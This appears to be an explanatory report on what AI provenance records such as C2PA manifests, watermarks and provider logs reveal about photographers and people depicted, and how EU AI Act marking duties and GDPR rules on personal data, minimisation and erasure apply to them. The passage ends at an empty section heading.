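# Privacy and the disclosure of AI provenance: what a record of origin must say, and whom it may identify

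## What a provenance record contains and whom it can identify

A provenance record is information attached to content, or recoverable from it, about how people and machines made and changed it. Digital cameras have long written a simple one into every photograph, giving the date, the exposure and often the place. Interest in provenance records grew once generative AI let anyone produce a convincing picture, voice or video of something that never happened, and governments responded with disclosure rules. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) lists laws in the European Union, California, China and South Korea that require companies to mark or label AI output.

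The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes an open standard for digitally signed provenance records. Some cameras, phones, editing programs and image generators already write such records, often automatically.

A record detailed enough to show how a picture was made can also show who made it, where that person stood and who else was there. Only some of that detail is necessary for the disclosure to work.

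### One photograph and its record

Suppose a freelance photographer covers a nurses' strike. She takes a picture outside the hospital with a phone that writes C2PA records, opens the file in an editing program, and uses an AI tool to erase a man who had wandered into the background. She then sends the picture to a newspaper. The kinds of information in the table are real, and most of them appear in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper with worked examples, or in the standard's technical specification, C2PA (2026).

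| Field | What it could hold for this picture |
|---|---|
| AI flag | A code for "photograph altered with a generative model" |
| Provider, model and version | The editing program and its version number; the name and web address of the AI model |
| Time | The moment of the AI edit, to the second, and the moment of capture |
| Unique identifier | A long string that no other record shares |
| Edit list | "Opened", then "edited", with the pixel coordinates of the altered rectangle and a note on what was there |
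| Source files and thumbnails | A reference to the original photograph and a small copy of it |
| Prompt and settings | "Remove the man in the green jacket", plus the random seed the model used |
| Location | Latitude, longitude and altitude of the phone |
| Device | Make and model of the phone and its lens |
| Signer's certificate | The company whose software signed the record |
| Author's name | The photographer's name and a link to her verified account |

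Most of these fields are optional, and few pictures carry them all. The fields on edits and source files can reveal what was removed from a picture. In C2PA's example of an AI tool erasing part of a picture, the record includes the note "original content was a tree that was removed from the background". If the photographer had removed a man instead, the record could still mention him, and the thumbnail of the original might show his face.

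Prompts have the same problem. C2PA warns that a prompt may contain personal information and tells software makers to get the consent of the prompt's author before embedding it. This is sensible, but the author's consent does not cover other people the prompt describes, such as the man in the green jacket.

### Four ways to carry the information

Signed metadata is data attached to a file with a digital signature, which lets software detect later changes. (Older formats such as Exif, which most cameras use, have no signature, and anyone can edit them.) Anyone who has the file can read the metadata. A viewer on a news site may see only a one-line summary, but World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* stresses that companies handling the file out of the viewer's sight get every detail that hasn't been removed. Metadata is easily lost, since many social media platforms strip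 it from uploads.

A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the content's pixels or sound that people do not notice but a detector can read. A robust watermark survives resizing and compression. It usually has room for little more than a reference number, which links to fuller information stored elsewhere. Only people with access to the detector can read that number. Young and colleagues distinguish private detectors for a company's own staff, restricted ones for selected partners such as journalists, and public ones.

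Fingerprinting software computes a compact description of the content, much as music-recognition apps do with a song, and looks for a match in a database. Accepting near matches helps it recognize a picture that a platform has shrunk, but also produces mistakes, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person check the results. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, so someone who wants to stay anonymous has nothing to delete. As long as the picture still looks much the same, its fingerprint will too.

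Finally, the provider's log records which account asked for what, and when. The AI company keeps this log on its own servers rather than attaching it to the picture. The company can read it, as can a court with the power to demand it or a thief who breaks in, but the public cannot.

These carriers work together. In its implementation guidance, C2PA describes a photojournalist, Alice, whose picture loses its metadata on social media. A publisher has stored a copy of the signed record in a manifest repository, a searchable database of such records. A reader's browser computes the picture's fingerprint, sends it to a lookup service and gets the record back. This restores Alice's credit line, but if she has since removed something from the record, the lookup may return the earlier version. C2PA recommends telling creators about this risk before they opt in. The query also reveals the reader's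 interest in the picture, so the guidance recommends asking readers before their software sends one.

### Inside a signed record

C2PA calls a signed record a manifest. It begins with assertions, each of which records one thing, such as the phone and its location, the list of edits, or the thumbnail. For each assertion, the software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. It then writes a claim, essentially a list of the assertions with their hashes, and signs the claim with a private key. One assertion holds a hash of the picture file, which ties the manifest to that file.

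Suppose someone changes the location in the signed assertion from the hospital to a street across town. The hash of the altered assertion no longer matches the hash in the claim. Changing the claim to match invalidates the signature, and nobody can produce a new signature under the same certificate without the private key. Attaching the whole manifest to another picture also fails, because that file's hash won't match the one in the manifest. This design also makes it harder to remove private information after signing. Deleting a field looks like tampering, so the standard needs a special procedure for removing one.

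The signature comes with a certificate, an electronic document in which a certification authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular holder, whom C2PA calls the signer. The signer is usually the vendor whose software or hardware produced the record, not the photographer, according to *Identity Assertion* (2024). That specification, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), describes an add-on for people who want their names in the file. How much a certificate reveals depends on how widely the vendor shares it. If every copy of an editing program uses the same certificate, it points to a company, but a certificate used by only one phone points to whoever carries that phone.

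This separation dates from January 2024. Earlier versions of the standard could include "identified humans", but version 2.0 dropped them in what its drafters called a "philosophical change". CAWG started work a month later. According to World Privacy Forum, the drafters wanted to keep how a file was made separate from who made it.

Editing a picture adds a new manifest and normally leaves the earlier ones in place. The strike photograph carries one manifest from the phone and another from the editing program, which refers back to the first. The location the phone recorded therefore stays with the edited picture until someone removes it, even if the editing program did not collect location data.

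### Who can be identified, and how

The people most obviously at risk of being identified are authors and users, such as photographers and anyone who types a prompt into an AI tool.

Deployers are the organisations that use an AI system in their work. The newspaper would be a deployer if its own picture desk had erased the man. An organisation has no private life, but it may not want competitors to learn which AI supplier it uses. Naming a one-person business also identifies the person who runs it.

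The last group is the people who appear in the content or in the model's training data. C2PA gives the example of a video record with the entry "AI Face Replacement — Speaker A", which includes the seconds and the part of the screen where the face appears. A careless editor could put the speaker's real name there. The standard also lets a record use hashes to refer to the dataset behind a model. Anyone who has the dataset could use a hash to confirm that the model was trained on it, and so on data about the people in it, although the hash itself shows no faces. These people have the least control over the record, because C2PA's opt-in principle is for creators and publishers and doesn't give people like the nurses outside the hospital a choice about what it includes.

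A record identifies someone most simply when a field contains their name. The CAWG add-on exists to provide such names and can draw on government identity documents, professional credentials or social media accounts. Names also appear in captions, copyright lines and prompts, where no designer planned for them.

More often, several fields that are harmless on their own identify someone when combined. Thousands of people own the photographer's model of phone, and dozens may have stood outside the hospital that morning, but probably only one used that phone at that spot at 8:14 and 20 seconds. In its assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) rates both the severity and the likelihood of this kind of disclosure as high, and gives the example of a human rights activist who includes a location by accident and becomes a target. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, cites the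 case of John McAfee, the software entrepreneur. In 2012, while McAfee was in hiding, a magazine published a photograph of him with the GPS coordinates still in the file. They placed him in Guatemala, so the location field exposed the person photographed rather than the photographer.

Repeating an identifier across records can also expose a person. If an anonymous protest picture and a signed holiday picture contain the same device identifier, anyone who has both can get the missing name from the holiday picture. Privacy engineers call this linkability, the ability to tell that two records come from the same person or device.

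The remaining way to identify someone is to match the record with someone else's log. The unique identifier in the strike photograph means nothing to a reader, but it identifies the photographer if the AI provider stored it next to an account. The random seed, a number that sets the starting point for the model, could serve the same purpose. C2PA shows one with ten digits, which together with the time of the edit would probably be enough to find a single entry in a provider's log. An outsider needs access to the log, but that access can pass from one party to another. The possible abuses C2PA lists include "bad actors" demanding sensitive information from manifest repositories and searches for all content from a given area.

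A promise to keep a signer's name confidential may offer little protection against a demand to reveal it. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show an affiliation with a news agency without giving their name. The agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer either, so that nobody can force it to. Deleting the author field does not protect the photographer if the agency's records still connect each signature to a staff member.

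### What the disclosure is for

Whether a field belongs in the record depends on the reason for disclosing anything. There are five common reasons:

1. showing that AI was involved;
2. showing which system was involved;
3. showing that the record is genuine;
4. supporting a claim about time or place;
5. finding the person responsible.

A reader who wants to know whether the strike photograph is untouched needs only the AI flag, a single code showing that it was altered. The edit list is also useful because it shows what was changed, and erasing a passer-by is different from inserting a crowd. Neither the flag nor the list has to include anyone's name.

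To show which system was involved, a record must name the provider or model, perhaps with a version number. The code that Google (2026) published for the standard's AI disclosure assertion requires the type of model but makes its name and identifier optional.

Showing that a record is genuine requires the signature, the hash of the picture and a certificate that readers have reason to trust. A valid record does not prove that the content is true, as Young and colleagues point out, and readers still have to decide whether they trust the signer. World Privacy Forum reports that some news organisations conclude that identity is the most important part of the record. Identity does matter, but it can be the newspaper's, because readers who trust the paper do not also need the freelancer's name.

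Time and place are harder, because the same detail provides evidence and creates danger. Exact coordinates are a good answer to a critic who alleges that the picture comes from a different strike, but a hostile employer would look for them too. They also may not be good evidence. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores GPS data in a part of the file that the signature does not protect. They changed the location in a test picture, and a validation tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. They also managed to replace the trusted timestamps that C2PA records can carry. A coordinate outside the signature can lead a pursuer to the photographer, but it should not convince a sceptic.

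Only the last purpose is to identify someone, and the victim of a fraudulent deepfake has a strong interest in that. But finding the person responsible does not require a public name either. An identifier that the provider can match with its log, on a lawful request, may be enough, though somebody has to keep that log.

### Three terms from data protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. Even without a name, a location or a serial number can qualify if it can be linked to someone, though lawyers disagree about how easy it must be to make that link.

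A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The company behind the editing program could be a controller if it decides, for its own purposes, to collect and keep users' prompts. The newspaper could also be one when it decides to publish the photograph with its record intact. A single picture may have several controllers, some of whom the photographer has never dealt with.

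The principle of data minimisation requires controllers to limit personal data to what their purpose needs, so the data they may include depends on the purpose they choose. The newspaper may need the photographer's coordinates to prove that the picture shows this hospital, but it does not need them if it only wants to tell readers about the AI edit.

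## The EU marking duty and the GDPR

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark the output of generative AI. A mark can contain personal data, which the GDPR requires companies to keep to a minimum. The two laws mostly do not conflict, because a company can comply with the marking duty without identifying anyone, and adding a name or an account number to the mark is its own choice. Deepfakes of living people are a harder problem. The AI Act requires only a label on such a deepfake, but the GDPR may require the maker to tell the person depicted who made it.

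### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names. They must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make the marks detectable. A hidden mark that nobody outside the company can read is not enough, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The law also requires the marking technique to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

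Article 50(4) requires deployers, who use AI systems in their work, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest was written by AI. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

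Whether the photograph of the nurses' strike, with one man erased, needs a mark or a label depends on context. Freelance work counts as professional, so the photographer is a deployer unless the newspaper controlled how she used the AI tool. The European Commission lists removing a person among the edits that require a machine-readable mark if the removal changes the picture's meaning and substance. It also gives "removing passerby" as an example of an edit that may be too minor to create a deepfake, but warns that substantial changes to the background of journalistic images may mislead people. The photographer probably owes readers a label under Article 50(4) if the man was the hospital's director, but probably not if he was a stranger on his way to the bus.

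Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market got extra time for marking, until 2 December 2026 according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), and that deadline has now passed. Nobody has to go back and mark images or videos from before August, but a deployer who now publishes older AI-written text must label it if it falls under Article 50(4).

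A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The GDPR has its own fines, up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaches of its basic principles, and separate authorities enforce it. A provider can therefore be fined for putting either too little or too much in a record.

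### How content was made and who made it

Under point 94 of the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty concerns "how the content has been created and its artificial origin", not who created it. Marking and detection must therefore comply with data protection law, and "the information related to the creator of the content should not be processed" for these purposes. Companies should delete any other personal data as soon as detection has served its purpose.

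The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the wording of Article 50(2) favours the European Commission's narrower reading, because it requires output to be detectable as artificially generated or manipulated, and a user's name does not make output more detectable. The argument for more identification is that the Commission describes the aim of marking output under Article 50(2) as helping people "verify its origin", and names fraud and impersonation among the risks. Tracing makers might well deter fraud.

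Under the Act, providers are also "not required to record or keep a full provenance chain", according to point 73, although they may use provenance records to comply. The duty does not require the strike photograph's edit list, source file or thumbnail. The AI flag alone could be enough if the mark is robust and people can detect it.

The preamble to the Act mentions logging as one possible technique, along with watermarks, metadata and fingerprints. To recognise its own output, a provider only has to log a fingerprint of each picture, without the account name, so the mention of logging is not in itself permission to keep a list of who made what.

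Checking for a watermark can expose the person who checks, much as a fingerprint lookup can. A journalist who uploads a leaked photograph to a provider's website reveals having it, whereas software on the journalist's own computer can check it without sending the provider anything. In point 76 the European Commission describes public detection tools that would "ideally" run on the user's device. Where suitable standards do not exist yet, especially for watermarks, providers may use their own detectors for a limited time, until there is a common solution that is secure, preserves privacy and can run locally. Local detection is a goal for now, not a firm requirement. But the GDPR already applies to the uploads, and a provider would need a good reason to keep them after returning the result.

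Article 50(2) exempts standard editing, and the Commission's examples include blurring or pixelating faces. The photographer could therefore blur every nurse's face with an AI tool without triggering the marking duty. This exception helps people in pictures, because a mark might make readers distrust a picture whose only alteration protects someone. But a documentary maker who replaces a frightened witness's face with an invented one needs the mark, and probably a label too, because viewers might take the face for real. Neither the mark nor the label has to reveal whose face was replaced.

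### When a metadata field is personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. Whether a serial number or a random string counts as personal data depends on who holds it and what else they can find out, a test the Court of Justice has developed over several cases.

In *Breyer* (2016), a German politician objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The government could not tell from an address who had visited, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court held that the address was personal data in the government's hands if the government had legal means, reasonably likely to be used, of getting the identifying information from the provider. German law seemed to offer such means, for example after a cyberattack. The address would not be personal data in the government's hands if the law prohibited identifying the visitor or if doing so took disproportionate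 effort. The case concerned the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR uses much the same test.

The unique identifier in the strike photograph works like that IP address. The AI provider has a log that connects the identifier to an account, so the identifier is clearly personal data for the provider. The newspaper does not have the log, so whether the identifier is personal data for the newspaper depends on whether the newspaper could realistically get the account holder's name, perhaps through a court. An ordinary reader probably could not get the name.

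The same reasoning applies to device numbers. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (2023), the Court held that the identification number manufacturers give each vehicle is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to the owner, even though it describes a vehicle and not a person. A camera's serial number seems hard to distinguish from a vehicle's identification number.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025) is the most important recent decision. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with each name replaced by a code that only the SRB could match to a person. Several respondents complained that nobody had told them their comments would go to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which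 oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agreed, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

The Court held that coded data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. They might not have been personal for Deloitte, if it had no reasonable way of identifying the commenters. But the SRB could identify them, and it had to tell them about recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that writes a traceable identifier into pictures should tell its users so at the start, even if the identifier means nothing to readers.

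Under the judgment, if a recipient may have reasonable means of identifying the person, for instance by cross-checking with other data, the data count as personal both for the transfer and for what the recipient does with them afterwards. Deloitte was a single known recipient, but a published photograph can reach anyone, including someone who has another picture with the same device identifier and a name attached. A company that publishes such identifiers will have difficulty arguing that they are anonymous.

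Even the AI flag can be personal data. It reveals little about anyone on an uncredited picture, but next to a photographer's credit line it shows that she used AI, which some editors would hold against her. The GDPR does not prohibit the flag for that reason, but it requires a legal basis for it.

### What the legal obligation covers

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. One, in Article 6(1)(c), is that the processing is necessary for the controller to comply with a legal obligation. A provider can rely on this for the AI flag, because Article 50(2) of the AI Act obliges it to mark its output. The photographer can rely on it for a label if her picture is a deepfake.

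The Court of Justice reads "necessary" strictly, so processing is not necessary if something less intrusive would work just as well. A provider that adds the user's account number to the mark cannot rely on Article 50(2) to justify including it, because the mark works without the number.

Privacy regulators have reasoned in the same way about another EU law. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considered the duty of online platforms to protect children under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The board accepts that this duty can justify processing personal data, but only if the platform demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It tells platforms to avoid age checks that enable unambiguous identification of users, and not to store the resulting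 age permanently on the basis of that duty alone. A platform does not need to know who a user is to find out whether they are old enough. The argument is even stronger for marking, because an age check has to process some information about a person, whereas a mark may contain none.

The board similarly clarified that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless strictly necessary. Respondents to its consultation welcomed this, according to the EDPB's (2026) summary.

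Article 6(1)(c) is also unavailable to anyone who has no legal duty. A social media platform that only distributes other people's pictures is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but this does not legally oblige them to do so. If the preserved record contains the photographer's name and coordinates, the platform needs another legal basis.

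The most likely legal basis is legitimate interests, which private companies also use when they scrape the web for training data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) sets out three conditions. The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or rights of the person concerned must not take precedence. Helping users recognise AI content is surely a legitimate interest for a platform. But a photographer who could lose her job or her freedom if strangers knew her location has a much stronger interest than a merely curious reader.

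The GDPR allows a photographer who wants credit for her work to consent to having her name in the record, or to agree to it in a contract. Her consent must be a free choice, and she can withdraw it later. If a program refuses to export a picture until the user agrees to include her name, it would be hard to show that she consented freely.

### Minimisation, storage and default settings

Article 5 of the GDPR limits how much personal data a controller may process and how long it may keep the data in identifiable form. The limit on amount, called data minimisation, gives the same result as the necessity test. A controller with an additional purpose, such as proving where the strike took place, may be able to justify recording more than the AI flag, but it should decide on that purpose and tell people about it before collecting the data.

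The storage limit is harder to apply to data inside a file. A company can set its server to delete a log entry after 90 days, but it cannot do the same for a name inside a picture that thousands of people have downloaded. In effect, the company has to decide about storage before it writes the record, and data that it will later have to delete are safer on a server than in the file.

This also affects the choice of marking technique. A provider that relies on fingerprints has to keep them for as long as it wants to recognise its output, which may be many years. If it stores each fingerprint with an account number, it also keeps a record of who made what for just as long. If it stores the fingerprints separately and deletes the link to the account, it can still detect its output while respecting the limit.

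Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems and settings. By default, they must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Software that automatically puts a user's name in the metadata of a picture intended for the web does essentially that, so it should include the name only if the user chooses to.

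Article 25 does not cover every software maker, because it applies only to controllers. If the editing program runs entirely on the photographer's laptop and sends nothing back, its maker may never handle her data. The photographer then becomes responsible for whatever the program writes about other people, such as a note describing the man she erased, though she may not know that the note exists. The GDPR's preamble encourages software makers to take data protection into account but does not oblige them to.

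### Erasing a name from signed copies

Suppose the photographer agreed to include her name in the signed record, and the software vendor stored a copy in a public repository. After the picture spreads, she receives threats, withdraws her consent and asks for erasure under Article 17.

The vendor must delete her name from its own systems, including the repository, unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. Article 17 exempts data that the controller is legally obliged to process, but that exemption covers only the AI flag, not her name. The vendor also cannot refuse on the grounds that the record is signed, because C2PA provides a redaction procedure and the GDPR has no exception for records that are hard to change.

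Under Article 19, the vendor must also tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Because it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that she wants copies and links erased, taking into account the available technology and the cost. The Court of Justice applied these rules to a telephone directory in *Proximus* (2022). A subscriber had asked for the removal of his details, which the publisher had passed on to other directories. The Court held that the publisher had to inform those directories of his request, and that a regulator could order it to take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

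So the law requires the vendor to pass on the erasure request, but not to recover every copy. A newspaper with the picture in its archive is a separate controller and must make its own decision on the request. It may be able to refuse, since Article 17 has an exception for freedom of expression and information. Someone who has saved the picture on a phone for private use has no duty to erase it. The threats may well come from such a person, in which case erasure will not help the photographer.

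Even if the newspaper wants to help, the quickest way to remove her name is to strip all the metadata, which also removes the AI flag. The European Commission encourages publishers to keep such marks, and readers benefit from them. If the record stores her name separately from the flag, the newspaper can delete the name and keep the flag.

A better method is to leave the name out of the file. The record can contain a random identifier, different for each picture, and the vendor can keep the matching name on its server. When the photographer asks for erasure, the vendor deletes that entry. Every copy of the picture still contains the identifier, but nobody can use it to look her up. The method fails if someone has already copied the vendor's list, or if all her pictures share the same identifier, which makes them linkable. It also depends on the vendor deleting the entry, which she cannot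 easily check.

### Where the GDPR requires a name

In all these cases the GDPR limits what a record may reveal. For deepfakes of living people it can work in the opposite direction.

Suppose an advertising agency makes a video in which a well-known actor seems to recommend a clinic. Under Article 50(4), the agency must disclose that the video is artificial, but it does not have to say who made it. The European Commission notes in point 127 that deployers are also controllers if their deepfake includes information about an identifiable living person. The agency therefore needs a legal basis for using the actor's face and voice, and it must inform the actor about the processing.

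If the agency took the actor's likeness from existing films and photographs, Article 14 of the GDPR specifies what it must tell the actor. The agency must give its identity and contact details, the purpose and legal basis of the processing, the source of the data and the actor's rights. It must do so within a month, or by the time it first discloses the data to someone else if that is sooner. For a video intended for the public, the agency must therefore inform the actor by the day of publication at the latest.

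The two laws differ because they inform different people for different reasons. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as a product safety law with a concern for individual rights. The GDPR protects a fundamental right directly. Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, told a conference in Dublin that transparency under the GDPR allows people to exercise their rights, while transparency about AI can help build trust in the technology (Roccia, *A view from Brussels*). Viewers of the clinic's video need to know that it is fake, while the actor, who probably knows that already, needs to know whom to sue.

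This difference also makes it possible to comply with both laws. The agency must tell the actor its name, and a letter or an email is enough. It does not have to add its name to an author field in the file's metadata, where every viewer could read it.

Article 14 excuses a controller from giving notice if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts that companies scraping the web for training data may not have to inform people individually, depending on how they design the processing. Such a company may have data on millions of people whom it cannot contact. The maker of a single video about a famous actor could hardly claim that giving notice is impossible or disproportionate, since the actor has an agent with a public address. A deepfake crowd scene with twenty recognisable strangers is harder to judge.

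The labelling duty and the GDPR also cover different images and videos. A realistic video of a person who never existed can count as a deepfake, since the Commission includes people who could plausibly exist, but there is nobody to notify under the GDPR. The same is true of a digital copy of a dead actor, because the GDPR protects only the living. A cartoon of a living politician may be too obviously unreal to need a label but still be personal data.

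Makers who mean harm will not write to their victims, but the Court of Justice has put some of the burden on websites. In *Russmedia* (2025), an unknown person had placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the marketplace was itself a controller. Before it publishes an advertisement containing sensitive data, such as data about someone's sex life, it must establish who the advertiser is and check whether that is the person the data concern. If not, it must refuse publication unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The judgment shows that the GDPR does not always favour anonymity, but it concerned marketplaces and sensitive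 data, and it is not clear how far it extends to other platforms.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 add two identification rules. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose on whose behalf it is acting when it deals with people. Publishers who rely on the editorial exception for AI-written text should make public who holds editorial responsibility. They can name a company or a function instead of an individual, either on a web page or in a printed notice. Neither rule requires a name in a picture's metadata.

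### Journalism, art and private life

Both laws have exceptions for expression and for private activities, but the exceptions do not match.

| Activity | Label under Article 50(4) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A private person posts a deepfake of a neighbour on a public page | Not required | Applies |
| A newspaper publishes a deepfake image | Required | National exceptions for journalism may apply |
| A newspaper publishes AI-written text after editorial review | Not required if someone holds editorial responsibility | National exceptions for journalism may apply |
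| A film or satirical programme includes a deepfake of a living person | Required, in a form that does not spoil the work | National exceptions for artistic expression may apply |

The mismatch is greatest for private individuals. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers, and the European Commission applies this exemption to deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. The provider still has to mark the output. The GDPR also exempts personal and household activities, but the Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put information about her colleagues on a web page. The Court held that publishing on the internet to an indefinite number of people was not a household activity. Someone who posts a deepfake of a neighbour on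 a public page therefore does not have to label it under the AI Act, but is probably a controller under the GDPR, who must have a legal basis and inform the neighbour. Sending the same picture to a few relatives would probably fall within both exceptions.

Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to provide exemptions for journalism in national law where these are necessary to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. The exemptions can set aside most of the GDPR's chapters, including the duty to tell people that their data is being collected or used. Without an exemption, a newspaper investigating a politician would have to tell the politician about it. The exemptions can also cover people who are not professional journalists. In *Buivids* (2019), a man in Latvia had filmed police officers taking his statement and put the video on YouTube. The Court held that this could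 count as journalism if his sole aim was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public.

The AI Act is stricter about newspapers' images than about their text. AI-written text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, including its facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. A spelling check does not count as review. This exception does not cover deepfake images, so a newspaper that publishes one it made must label it even if its editors have examined it carefully.

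Artists and satirists must also disclose deepfakes, but if the artistic or satirical character of the work is evident to the audience, they can do so in a way that does not hamper its display or enjoyment. This lighter rule does not change their position under the GDPR, and the European Commission states that it does not excuse them from respecting other people's data protection rights. A satirist who wants to stay unknown to the minister she mocks has to rely on the national law that implements Article 85 of the GDPR. That protection varies between member states, which is a problem when people can watch her video in all 27.

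### Guidelines and amendments in progress

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but these are late. In March 2026 a Commission official announced a draft for public consultation "in the coming months", according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*. In June Roccia reported that a first version could come soon and a final one by the end of the year, with transparency among the subjects. The Commission's July guidelines still described them as "under preparation" in the passage on deepfakes and controllers. They do not seem to have appeared since. *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė's 3 December review of November's developments in EU digital policy, does not list them.

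The definition of personal data is also under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under its version of the GDPR, information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person, even if someone else could. This resembles the Court's finding about Deloitte. But the proposal went further by adding that information would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. A camera maker that does not know who owns its cameras could then argue that the GDPR does not cover the serial numbers it writes into photographs, even if strangers could use them to find the owners.

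The EDPB and the EDPS objected. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The governments of the member states also opposed it. The position they agreed on 21 October 2026, described in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done by late October. In early December, Pliauškaitė described the proposal as still going through the legislative process. For now the Court's case law applies unchanged, and a company that writes a unique number into a picture has to consider what the picture's recipients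 could find out from it.

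## The EU code of practice on marking: what the metadata may say

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output but does not specify what the mark should contain. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, supplies much of that detail. The compulsory part of the metadata is little more than a signed statement that AI was involved. The code discourages companies from adding private information but does not prohibit it, and it has no clear rule for removing such information.

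### What signing means, and who has signed

Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code after three rounds of consultation. It adds no obligations to those in the AI Act, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that sign benefit because regulators will concentrate on whether they follow the code. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, found the code adequate for this purpose on 8 and 9 July.

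Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the authorities still decide whether a company that signs the code complies with the Act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way and may face closer scrutiny.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for what signatories must do to comply with Article 50, "encouraged" for what is voluntary but recommended, and "may" for what is voluntary or a free choice of method. Much of the privacy wording uses "encouraged".

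By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the section for deployers had 219. Adobe, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list of signatories. If the photographer at the nurses' strike used an editing program from a company that has not signed, the AI Act and the GDPR still apply to that company, but the code's privacy wording does not.

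### Two layers of marking

The drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets the Act's requirements for online content. Signatories must therefore mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs neither. One layer is also enough for certain physical products, mainly instructive ones, that keep their output from leaving the device. In future, signatories may rely on a single technique if they can prove that it works at least as well.

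Having two layers helps people who want to remove private information. If the newspaper strips all the metadata from the strike photograph to delete the photographer's name, the watermark should still show that AI altered the picture.

### What the metadata must contain

Measure 1.1.1 requires signatories to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and to sign and time-stamp the record. For the strike photograph, the required record would contain an AI flag, a signature and a time, but no name, location or prompt.

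Even this short record reveals more than the flag, because the certificate normally identifies the provider or its software supplier, and the time stamp could help someone find the request in the provider's log.

The flag may also be less informative than it was in the March draft. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, asked for "whether the content is AI-generated or whether it is AI-manipulated", which suggests two different values. The final wording, "whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated", could allow one value for both. A real photograph with one man erased might then carry the same flag as a fully generated image of a strike that never happened.

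Readers would learn more from the optional Measure 1.3, which encourages signatories to add the name of the AI system, the provider's company name, the time of generation or editing, and the type of operation, such as "object removal". Signatories may also add the model's identifier and version number. Readers who saw "object removal" would know that something is missing from the strike photograph, but they would not get a description of the man in the green jacket, which a full C2PA edit list might include.

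### Watermarks, logs and detectors

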